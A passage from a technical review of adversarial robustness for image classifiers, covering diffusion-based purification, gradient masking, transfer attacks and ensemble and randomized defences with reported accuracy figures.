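Majority voting seems the sensible way to deploy such a defence because it removes most of the benefit of retrying an attack, although it multiplies the computation by the number of votes. With voting, DiffPure's accuracy under attack is about 39% at 8/255, lower than that of the 2018 adversarially trained network, which needs only a single pass through the classifier. Its clean accuracy of 91.02% is about four points higher than that network's.

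Kassis and colleagues also report near-zero accuracy under majority voting for a low-frequency attack that has no per-pixel limit. The attack instead limits LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the features another neural network extracts from the original and altered images. It passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters and tunes their weights separately at every pixel. The changes therefore spread over neighbouring pixels, and the purifier's noise does not easily mask them. With LPIPS at most 0.05, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 votes, and to 0% on ImageNet.

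DiffPure followed by an adversarially trained classifier kept 0.78% accuracy under the same attack. The attack exposes a weakness to smooth changes, which neither defence was built for. It doesn't lower the 39% figure, which is for changes of at most 8/255 per colour value.

The missing guidance gradients mattered most for MimicDiffusion (2024), which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attack that ignores the guidance therefore cannot backpropagate to the input. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradient in their attack and measured 2.73% under the worst-of-several rule and 25.78% by majority vote, both with 128 purifications.

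### Why purification helps at all

Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean ones, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them back. On CIFAR-10, the l2 distance between PGD examples and the clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The largest change to any one colour value rose tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.316. The images also scored lower on a standard measure of structural similarity to the originals. The same happened with other attacks, with random noise, with DDIM sampling and on ImageNet.

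A weaker version of the explanation is that purified images are, as a group, more typical of natural images. Liu and Wei confirmed this with a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. However, a smaller difference did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy across purifiers and stopping times.

Most of an image's movement during purification comes from the purifier's randomness. When Liu and Wei purified one image with different noise, its directions of movement had an average correlation of 0.22. When they purified many slightly disturbed copies with the same noise, the correlation was 0.93. The copies also converged, with the radius of the cloud shrinking from about 1.00 to 0.24.

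This shrinking is the real protection. Purification with fixed noise moves the clean image to some new point, which usually has the right label, and squeezes the surrounding images towards that point. An attacker who may move an image by 8/255 ends up with a much smaller effective perturbation when the classifier sees it. Liu and Wei define the compression rate as

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where f is the purifier with its noise fixed and δ is a small random disturbance. A rate of 0.23 means that 23% of the disturbance's length survives. For DDPM sampling on CIFAR-10, they found:

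| Noising steps | Compression rate | Accuracy with randomness fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At 100 steps, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to the equivalent of about 1.8/255, which still fools an ordinary classifier on most images. Liu and Wei used this shrinkage to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. They measured the largest perturbation the classifier alone tolerates on each image, then calculated the share of images on which it could withstand the shrunken perturbation. For DDPM sampling, they predicted 26.0% accuracy and measured 23.7%. For DDIM sampling, which shrinks perturbations less, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. For a third version, which skips the forward noise, they predicted 40.9% but measured 34.9%.

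Their theory explains why the squeezing preserves the picture's content. Suppose natural images follow a bell curve that is wide in a few directions, those along the manifold, and narrow in all the others. Each denoising step moves a point towards regions of higher probability, and a disturbance in a direction with variance σ² shrinks by the factor 1 − h/σ², where h is the step size. With h = 0.01, a disturbance keeps 99% of its length per step in a wide direction with variance 1, and 50% in a narrow direction with variance 0.02. After five steps, 95% of the first remains and 3% of the second. The purifier therefore removes most of a disturbance off the manifold but leaves changes along it, including adversarial ones, almost untouched.

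The rest of the measured robustness comes from attackers following the wrong gradient. Perturbations that Liu and Wei built for two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws with EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given draw to 0.17. They argue that EOT is therefore a kind of transfer attack, because it optimises a perturbation against the average purifier, which is then used against one particular purifier.

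They call this part gradient masking, but some of the gap is a real benefit of keeping the random draw secret, because an attacker who cannot know the draw can do no better than the perturbation that works best on average. Their estimate of a 48-point gap is also too high, because it starts from the 71.9% accuracy left by plain PGD. Their own EOT attack left 59.3%, and the attack of Li and colleagues left 45.83% on a similar purifier, which would roughly halve the gap.

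### Repairs

Lee and Kim's fix was to purify the image several times, with gradually increasing noise. With eight rounds it reached 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attack, against 46.84% for DiffPure with the same classifier. *Keep It Real* objects that they tested the new defence only with the attack that had broken the old one. In that paper's small test, PGD at 8/255 reduced the new defence's accuracy to around 20%.

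ADBM, the method of Li and colleagues, retrains the diffusion model so that it treats the perturbation as part of the noise. If δ is the perturbation, the forward equation for an attacked image can be rearranged as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (η + c·δ), with c = √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)).

An ordinary diffusion model estimates only the noise η, so it tends to keep the perturbation δ as part of the image. ADBM fine-tunes an existing model on attacked images to estimate η plus a multiple of δ. This multiple is c at the chosen stopping time (about 3 at step 100) and shrinks as denoising proceeds, so the perturbation is removed along with the noise.

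Under the 200-step attack and the single-run rule, ADBM was on average a modest 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with similar clean accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested ADBM with transferred examples and query-only attacks. Liu and colleagues' related repair also trains the diffusion model on perturbations designed to fool the classifier, but first reshapes them to look like Gaussian noise.

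*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure. Its forward noise has a standard deviation of up to 16, compared with about 0.34 for DiffPure, on a scale where colour values span a range of 2. This destroys almost all of the picture, so during denoising NADD restores the content by mixing in a pull towards a random point a set distance from the input. The distance is meant to be large enough to leave the perturbation behind. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before denoising ends. When the researchers let it run to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero, because the pull restored the perturbation along with the picture.

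NADD reached 59.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, and 71.09% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255 it reached 44.23% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier. It is also faster, taking 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 47.

The ImageNet result is the weaker of the two. AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by 17 points in Lee and Kim's tests, and on NADD it gives a robust accuracy 12 points higher than PGD does. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that extra noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. Misleading attackers is the less dependable of Liu and Wei's two sources of robustness. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to the noise and the pull for future work. An attack on the pull is the obvious one to try, since the pull carries the perturbation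 back into the image.

Learned image compression is a faster way to rebuild an image. A compressor discards detail and a decoder fills it in. Some decoders are trained to make the result look realistic, so they invent plausible texture where the original is lost. *Keep It Real* tested several of these on ImageNet. The best, CRDR, is deterministic, so the attacker needs no EOT. It processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour.

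At 4/255, CRDR's accuracy depended heavily on how long the attack ran:

| PGD steps | CRDR, realistic setting | CRDR, less realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 16.24% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 9.38% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.24% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 7.68% |

Realism improved robustness at every attack length, but clean accuracy was only 62.02%, and at 8/255 the realistic setting kept just 6.46% accuracy after 400 steps. JPEG fell to 0.26% under 400 steps. The paper finds CRDR comparable to diffusion purifiers, at 35.88% against 38.71% for DiffPure. However, that comparison uses the ten-step attack, and CRDR's results show that ten steps are far too few. Placing CRDR in front of adversarially trained networks lowered the accuracy of all eleven tested.

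The compressor Hyperprior kept about 79% accuracy against the same 400-step attack, but this apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Replacing its gradient with random numbers left the accuracy unchanged, while BPDA with an imitation network cut it to 0.98%.

### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to another

An attacker may not have access to the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether an attack on one public purifier also works on others. They attacked a fast diffusion purifier that uses DDIM sampling with only three denoising steps, so computing full gradients took little compute. They used ordinary PGD with 40 steps, five random draws per step and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They then fed the same adversarial images, made from 500 images in an ImageNet-style test set, to eight other purifiers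 without any queries or adjustments.

The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Excluding the classifier with no purifier, where it succeeded 87.6% of the time, the average was 79.5%.

| Target | PGD on the bare classifier | PGD through the DDIM purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
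| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The purifiers cause errors on 2% to 13% of unaltered images, so a few points of each figure are not due to the attack. DiffPure and ContrastDiff, another diffusion purifier, did best, but each failed on more than half the images. The diffusion purifiers had looked safe against oblivious PGD, whose success rate against them was mostly 5% or 6%.

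To find out why the examples transfer, Wang and colleagues added random noise to an image and recorded which colour values in each purifier's output still changed. These sensitive values overlapped between every pair of purifiers, even JPEG and DiffPure, and stronger purifiers left fewer of them. A perturbation that survives a strong purifier therefore tends to affect values where weaker purifiers are also sensitive, but the reverse does not hold. Examples built against a simple mean filter succeeded against that filter every time but against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

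Every system in the experiment, including the one used to build the attack, ends in the same ResNet-50 classifier without adversarial training. Wang and colleagues chose this to isolate the purifier's effect, and the mean-filter result shows that a shared classifier is not enough for transfer. But an attacker who knew neither the purifier nor the classifier would face a harder task. When Wang and colleagues varied the classifiers instead, plain PGD examples at 4/255 transferred between ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time on average.

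## Ensembles of networks trained on subsets of the data

All the purifiers in that transfer test fed the same classifier, so an attacker had to fool only one network. An ensemble combines the answers of several networks, either by counting votes or by averaging their class probabilities. This helps only if, when a perturbation fools one member, most of the others still classify the input correctly. Designers therefore try to make the members different, and the easiest way is to train them on different data.

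### Bagging, partitions and specialists

Bagging (bootstrap aggregation) trains each network on its own random sample of the training set. For CIFAR-10, each sample contains 50,000 images drawn with replacement from the 50,000 available, so some images appear several times and others not at all. A sample misses a given image with probability (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. Each network therefore trains on about 63% of the images, and any two networks share about 40% of the whole set.

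Splitting the training images into disjoint subsets removes the overlap. With five networks, each would train on 10,000 images that no other network sees, and would lose some accuracy. Disjoint subsets also make it possible to prove robustness against an attacker who tampers with the training images, but the proof doesn't cover an attacker who alters the input at test time.

Specialist ensembles divide the classes, rather than the images, among their networks. Each specialist is trained to distinguish a few classes, and a generalist trained on all the classes also votes.

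All three methods rely on networks trained on different data making different mistakes. On clean images they do, to some degree. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, found that an ensemble of ten bagged CIFAR-10 networks labelled 84.15% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.15% for a single network.

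### What independent errors would give

Suppose an attack fools each of five networks on 30% of images, and whether it fools one has no bearing on the others. A majority vote fails when at least three are fooled, which happens with probability

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163.

If an attack fools each of five networks independently on 30% of images, a majority vote would fail on about 16% of images, roughly half as many as a single network. If the same perturbations fool all five networks together, the vote fails on 30%, so the other four networks add nothing. Voting can also make things worse, because if the attack fools each network independently on 60% of images, the vote fails on 68%.

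Even on clean images, networks' errors are far from independent. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019), in *n-ML*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with an average accuracy of 92.93%. If five such networks erred independently, all five would be right on 69.31% of images. In an actual ensemble, all five were right on 84.82%, because their errors largely overlapped.

### Attacking all the members at once

The 16% figure applies to an attacker who builds a perturbation for one network without considering the others. A white-box attacker can search all perturbations within the budget for one that fools any three of the five networks, so the rate at which perturbations transfer between networks no longer matters.

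Linear classifiers show how much harder this makes the attack. Suppose there are five classifiers like the earlier one, each with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and the signs of the weights in one are unrelated to those in the others. Each gives a picture of a cat a score of 0.4, where a negative score means "dog". The attacker may change each input number by up to 8/255.

| Networks the attacker aims at | Fall in each of their scores | New score | Result of the vote |
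|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.96 | −0.56 | cat, 4 to 1 |
| Three | 0.48 | −0.08 | dog, 3 to 2 |
| All five | 0.36 | 0.04 | cat, 5 to 0 |

An attacker targeting three networks moves each input number in the direction that lowers at least two of their three scores. For each of these networks, three quarters of the changes lower its score and one quarter raise it, so the score falls by half the maximum. The other networks' scores shift by only about 0.02.

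Adversarial examples practically never transfer between these classifiers, but the vote still fails. Even when the networks are completely independent, the attacker needs only twice the perturbation to fool three of them (6.6/255) as to fool one (3.3/255). Under an l2 constraint, fooling n unrelated linear classifiers of this kind takes √n times the perturbation needed for one.

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The largest change to any colour value averaged 0.008, or about 2/255. If that network behaved like the linear networks, fooling three unrelated copies would take a change of about 4/255, half the usual budget.

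Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same geometry in terms of directions. Half of all directions lower one network's confidence in the right answer. If n networks have unrelated gradients, only about 1 direction in 2ⁿ lowers the confidence of all of them, or about 3% of directions for five networks. That would hamper an attacker who guessed at random, but a white-box attacker can find such a direction immediately, because stepping against the sum of the five gradients lowers all five confidences when the gradients are at right angles.

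### Transfer across disjoint training sets

Transfer still matters for attackers who cannot see the ensemble. The earliest evidence on it comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two small networks of different sizes, A and B, on the first half, and a third, C, with the same layout as A, on the second. Each network mislabelled about 2% of clean test digits. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network on each test digit, and also tested a version enlarged to an average pixel change of about 0.1.

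| Examples made for | Tested on | Error, smallest perturbation | Error, enlarged perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same half) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same half) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C (other half) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C (other half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (other half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (other half) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | C | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Training networks on different data reduced transfer. Nearly every enlarged adversarial example transferred between networks trained on the same half of the data, compared with 22% to 50% between networks with no training images in common. Those rates are still about ten to twenty times the error caused by random noise of the same size. The smallest perturbations barely transferred, so a defender who tested only those would have concluded that splitting the data worked well.

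*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) also used data subsets, training 50 networks on 10,000 random MNIST images each, and found that similar perturbations often fooled them.

On CIFAR-10, Ravikumar and colleagues measured transfer between networks that had the same training data and differed only in their random starting point. For one common architecture, 90% of PGD examples at 8/255 transferred, but only 5.5% of DeepFool examples did. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the attacked network's boundary, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. For a second architecture, 59% of PGD examples transferred. The rate can fall much further when architectures differ and the budget is smaller, as it did in the 2026 ImageNet test at 4/255. Transfer therefore depends on both the attack and the pair of networks, so a low rate under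 one attack is weak evidence of a low rate under another.

An attacker can also make adversarial examples transfer better by crafting them against several networks at once. Chen and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning*, crafted CIFAR-10 examples against ensembles of one to eight networks and tested them on two networks outside the ensemble. Examples crafted against larger ensembles fooled the outside networks more often. Keeping a few members of an ensemble secret is therefore weak protection if the attacker can train similar ones.

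### Patterns that every subset contains

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks with no training images in common share weaknesses because adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data, which help to predict the label but can be reversed by a small change.

For a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

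average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A feature that is useful but fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "dog".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "dog".
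3. Label the altered image "dog", although it still looks like a cat.
4. Train a new network on these images from scratch, and test it on the original, unaltered test set.

In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so everything a person can see in the picture pointed to the wrong answer.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
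|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, class fixed | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy, so the new networks had learned something from the perturbations that also held for real dogs. In the random version, traces of robust features might account for a little of the accuracy. The fixed version shows they are not the main explanation, because there they would have led the network to wrong answers.

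Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-class images, which they had built with a single network. As the account predicts, the better an architecture learned from those images, the more often adversarial examples made with that network fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture. Preetum Nakkiran made perturbations designed not to transfer, and networks could not learn the task from them. These perturbations also show that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network, so the account covers many adversarial examples but not all.

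This is discouraging for bagged or partitioned ensembles, because random subsets of the data contain the same non-robust features. Suppose one such feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the label. In a random set of 10,000 images, sampling error changes the measured correlation by only about 0.01, so five networks trained on disjoint fifths of CIFAR-10 would each find the feature at nearly the same strength.

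Changing the content of the images has more effect. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good robust accuracy on the original test set.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that, in principle, two networks would not share adversarial examples if each saw a different set of independent input features. The researchers trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell two handwritten digits apart, and over 60% of large perturbations transferred between them. After they added a marker to the two centre pixels that only the quadratic model could use, both models were still easy to fool, but by different perturbations. Photographs do not contain a separate signal of this kind. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*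 (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are related, and uses this relationship to build perturbations that transfer especially well.

### Tests of bagging and other cheap ensembles

Strauss and colleagues compared four ensembles of ten networks. The members differed only in their random starting weights in the first ensemble, in architecture in the second, in their bagged training sets in the third, and in Gaussian noise added to the training images in the fourth. They ran FGSM with a budget of 0.03 and an iterative attack, essentially PGD without the random start, with a budget of 0.02. Each attack used either the gradient of one member or the average gradient of all ten.

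| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Single network | Ten networks, random starts | Ten bagged networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.84% | 84.48% | 84.15% |
| FGSM, one member's gradient | 17.78% | 45.38% | 47.88% |
| FGSM, average gradient | | 33.02% | 35.71% |
| Iterative, one member's gradient | 11.92% | 52.32% | 56.15% |
| Iterative, average gradient | | 68.26% | 71.66% |

Bagging scored only about three points higher than ten networks trained on identical data, so most of the apparent gain came from using ten networks. Training on noisy images gave the best accuracy under attack and the worst on clean images.

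The 71.66% in the last row overstates the bagged ensemble's robustness. An attacker who knows all ten networks can attack just one of them, which reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 56.15%, so the attack in the last row looked stronger but was badly built. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients pointed towards different solutions and interfered with one another.

Ravikumar and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one member's gradient dominates the average. The usual loss makes this likely because a member's gradient is roughly proportional to the probability it assigns to wrong answers. A member that gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% contributes about a thousandth as much as one that the attack has already fooled, so the attack keeps targeting the fooled network. Ravikumar and colleagues propose averaging the directions of the gradients and ignoring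 their lengths.

The step size also weakened the iterative attack, which took eight steps of 0.0025 and so could use its full budget of 0.02 only if every step went in the same direction. Whenever conflicting gradients reversed a step, part of the budget went unused. After breaking another defence made of several networks, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it is very easy to make mistakes when combining the networks into one target, but that a simple method often works once the attacker finds it.

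Strauss and colleagues also reported that bagging scored 71.66% under the iterative attack, compared with 31.07% for adversarial training. The bagging figure was measured with the faulty attack, and the adversarial training followed an early recipe, so the comparison is weak evidence that bagging is the better defence.

### Specialists and detection by disagreement

Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné also used disagreement within an ensemble to detect adversarial examples, in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017). For each class, they found the classes that account for 80% of the mistakes that adversarial examples cause, and trained a specialist network on that group. At test time, the relevant specialists vote alongside a generalist trained on all classes, and the system's confidence is the share of votes for the winning class. A perturbation that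 fools the generalist should not fool every specialist, so the system treats low-confidence inputs as adversarial. Confidence fell on FGSM and DeepFool examples.

Within months, Warren He and colleagues attacked all the members of the ensemble together in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). The generalist and every relevant specialist gave the attacker's chosen label, so the ensemble classified the adversarial examples with the highest possible confidence. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) revived the idea with a simpler voting rule and reported that white-box attacks succeeded considerably less often than on a single network or an ordinary ensemble. Earlier attacks on ensembles contained mistakes, so a lower success rate is hard to interpret without evidence that the attack was sound.

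In *n-ML*, Sharif and colleagues go further and train the members to disagree. Before training, each network receives a random derangement, a reshuffling of the class list that leaves no class in place. The training data include ordinary images with their true labels and adversarial examples made for other, ordinary networks. If an adversarial example aims at class t, network i learns to answer dᵢ(t) instead:

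loss = (average loss on clean images) + λ · (average loss on adversarial examples with labels dᵢ(t)).

An image of a horse altered to be classified as "ship" might get the label "truck" from one network and "deer" from another. The system returns the majority label if at least τ networks agree on it, and otherwise rejects the input.

On CIFAR-10, each network gave the wrong answer it had been trained to give on 99.99% of adversarial examples made for ordinary networks not used in its training. An ensemble of nine such networks labelled 94.50% of clean images correctly, and no adversarial example at 8/255 succeeded when the attacker was unaware of the defence.

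Against white-box attackers, the advantage mostly disappeared. Sharif and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD towards each wrong class and counted an attack as successful if enough members agreed on that class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ensemble did about as well as adversarial training. On a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, an ensemble of 18 networks did better than the other defences tested, with 86% to 93% clean accuracy and at most 8.2% of attacks succeeding.

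Those white-box results are limited evidence because the defence's designers also built the attack, and the members had trained only on perturbations made in advance for ordinary networks, not for the members themselves. Some of the gain is still plausible, since fooling ten or more dissimilar networks takes a larger perturbation than fooling one, as the linear example shows. The method also needs many classes. With two classes there is only one derangement, so all the members would have to make the same mistake.

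### Training members to differ

If different data won't make networks differ, the training objective might. Three well-known methods take this route, and all train the members together.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, acts on the probabilities that the networks give to wrong classes. For each network, take those probabilities and scale them into a vector of length 1. Put the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix M. The diversity of the ensemble on that image is

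ED = det(MᵀM),

which is 0 if two networks divide their remaining probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if all the vectors are at right angles. For two networks, it equals one minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. Suppose both are 90% sure of "cat" and split the rest between "dog" and "deer". If one gives them 8% and 2% and the other 2% and 8%, the cosine is 0.47 and ED is 0.78.

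Training minimises the sum of the members' ordinary losses minus

α · H(average prediction) + β · log(ED),

taken as a whole, where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term is necessary, because without it the best solution is for every network to put 100% on the true class, which leaves nothing to diversify. The intended effect is that a perturbation that pushes one network towards "dog" pushes another towards "deer".

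The formula is computed only from the networks' outputs on training images, so it does not constrain how they respond to a changed image. The ensemble also averages probabilities, so an attacker does not need to make the members agree on a wrong class, only to give some wrong class a higher average probability than the true one.

Pang and colleagues' iterative attacks had the same step-size problem as the attack on bagging, because they set the step size by dividing the perturbation budget by the number of steps. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, later tests with more attack iterations showed that ADP was less robust than its designers had thought, and further white-box attacks supported this.

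Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, act on the gradients directly. Let gₐ be the gradient of network a's loss with respect to the input. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if the same change raises both losses fastest and −1 if a change that raises one lowers the other. Their gradient alignment loss is a smooth version of the largest cosine between any two members:

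GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs a < b,

and training minimises the average ordinary loss plus λ · GAL.

They designed the defence against attackers who have the training data and the architecture but not the weights, and tested it only against such attackers. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of five small CIFAR-10 networks under the strongest of five transfer attacks.

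| Training | Clean images | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial training on examples from other networks | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Misaligned gradients helped much less than adversarial training, and on their own gave almost no protection at the larger budget. In *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) note that such ensembles remain vulnerable to white-box attacks.

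Adam and Speciel give a geometric reason why the method adds less as the ensemble grows. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but five can't all be opposite to one another. For n networks, the largest cosine between any two gradients can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two networks, −0.25 for five, and approaches 0 as n grows. Networks trained separately already have gradients at roughly right angles, they say, so for large ensembles the extra term adds little to ordinary training.

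Networks with nearly unrelated gradients may share so many adversarial examples because a small overlap is enough. If a perturbation of 2/255 fools a network, one of 8/255 made for another network fools it even if only a quarter of the effect carries over. The gradient at the original image also describes the network only near that image, and PGD moves away from there.

*TRS* (2021) builds on that second point. The paper calls a network β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β for each unit of l2 distance. Suppose a perturbation of length ε is at right angles to a network's gradient, so that it has no effect to a first approximation. The loss can still rise by up to

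β · ε² / 2.

At ε = 0.5, this is 0.125 for β = 1 and 12.5 for β = 100. So without smoothness, two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly identical decision boundaries.

The paper proves bounds on the probability that an attack transfers. For smooth networks, the lower bound has roughly the form

C − k · √(1 − S),

where S is the smallest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input, and C and k depend on each network separately. Similar gradients therefore guarantee transfer, while an upper bound shows that perpendicular gradients combined with smoothness guarantee little of it. The training method penalises both similar gradients and lack of smoothness.

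In its designers' tests against eight white-box attacks, TRS beat six other ensembles, including ADP and the gradient alignment method. It also beat DVERGE, which tries to make each member rely on different non-robust features. These tests are the main evidence for TRS, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from diversity. A smoother network is usually harder to attack on its own, so a single member would probably keep part of the improvement.

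### Why low transfer is not enough

An ensemble can fail even when adversarial examples transfer poorly between its networks, because of how it combines their outputs. Bui and colleagues consider a system that averages the probabilities of two networks. Suppose a perturbation makes the first network give "dog" 95%, while the second still gives the correct label, "cat", 60% and "dog" 40%. The perturbation has not transferred, but the average for "dog" is 67.5%, so the ensemble answers "dog". Attacks such as PGD tend to produce confident mistakes like the first network's, which can outweigh a less confident correct answer in the average.

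Adam and Speciel give an extreme case of ten networks, one for each class, that each return their own class for every input. No perturbation can fool them all, and their diversity score is perfect, but the ensemble is useless. A diversity score is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy and robustness of the members.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier work in which two measures of diversity correlated strongly with ensemble robustness. Such a correlation is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure robustness, since a weak attack can make a diverse ensemble look robust because the members' gradients conflict. The paper adds that the robustness of mixtures of experts, in which an extra network decides how much weight each member gets, has been studied less.

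Bui and colleagues' method trains each member on adversarial examples made for it and for the other members. When another member's example fools a network, the training pushes that network towards giving equal probability to every class, so that its error can't dominate the ensemble's average. Training on adversarial examples may also make attacks transfer less between members. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that attacks transfer less between two networks trained on PGD examples than between two ordinary ones, and less still when the adversarially trained networks are larger.

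## Random choice of network and voting with guarantees

A white-box attacker who knows that every member of an ensemble will run on the input can search for one perturbation that defeats the whole vote. Some defences pick the network at random, so the attacker must choose a perturbation before knowing which network will answer. This has brought modest gains. Others keep the vote and prove how much tampering it can withstand. These results are stronger, but they cover tampering with the training data, not with the test image.

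### Drawing a network for each query

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, train a pool of networks on the same data from different random starting weights and draw one at random to answer each query. They assume that the attacker has full access to one network from the pool and builds an adversarial example for it. A newly drawn network then classifies that example. With 50 networks, the chance of drawing the attacked network is 2%. In a version that needs less computation, they add a little random noise to the weights of a single network at each query.

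Choosing a network at random protects the system only if adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks and the attacker lacks the rest of the pool. Zhou and colleagues accept that some of the networks must stay secret. A white-box attacker has all 50 networks and lacks only the result of the random draw.

In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2018) create many networks from one by placing autoencoders before the network and after its convolutional layers, then switching on a random selection of them. A network with seven such layers has eight positions for autoencoders, which gives 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, although the paper gives the number as 64. On handwritten digits, they used three positions, ran Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack against the version with all three autoencoders on, and tested the resulting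 adversarial images on the other arrangements.

| Autoencoders switched on | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All three | 97.7% |
| Input and second layer | 95.9% |
| Input and first layer | 89.2% |
| Input only | 77.5% |
| First and second layer | 0.3% |
| First layer only | 0.2% |
| Second layer only | 0.3% |

The attack transfers to every arrangement that has an autoencoder on the input and to almost none of the others, so the attacker may face roughly two kinds of network, however many arrangements there are. Adam and colleagues criticise MagNet because an attacker could easily average over its eight autoencoders, but their own digit network has only eight arrangements.

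### The game-theoretic argument

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat attack and defence in two-class classification as a game. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker, who knows the classifier, picks a perturbation for every input. The attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input altered or for the distance each input is moved.

They prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best replies to each other. The attacker's best move is to push inputs near the decision boundary across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where those inputs land, but this creates a new boundary, so the best attack changes.

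Their second theorem uses this cycle to improve on any fixed classifier. If a second classifier is trained as the best reply to the best attack on the first, a system that usually answers with the first and sometimes with the second has a lower penalised risk than the first alone. In their toy example, the attacker succeeds on 8 points against the ordinary boundary, 7 after adversarial training and 6.5 on average against an even mix.

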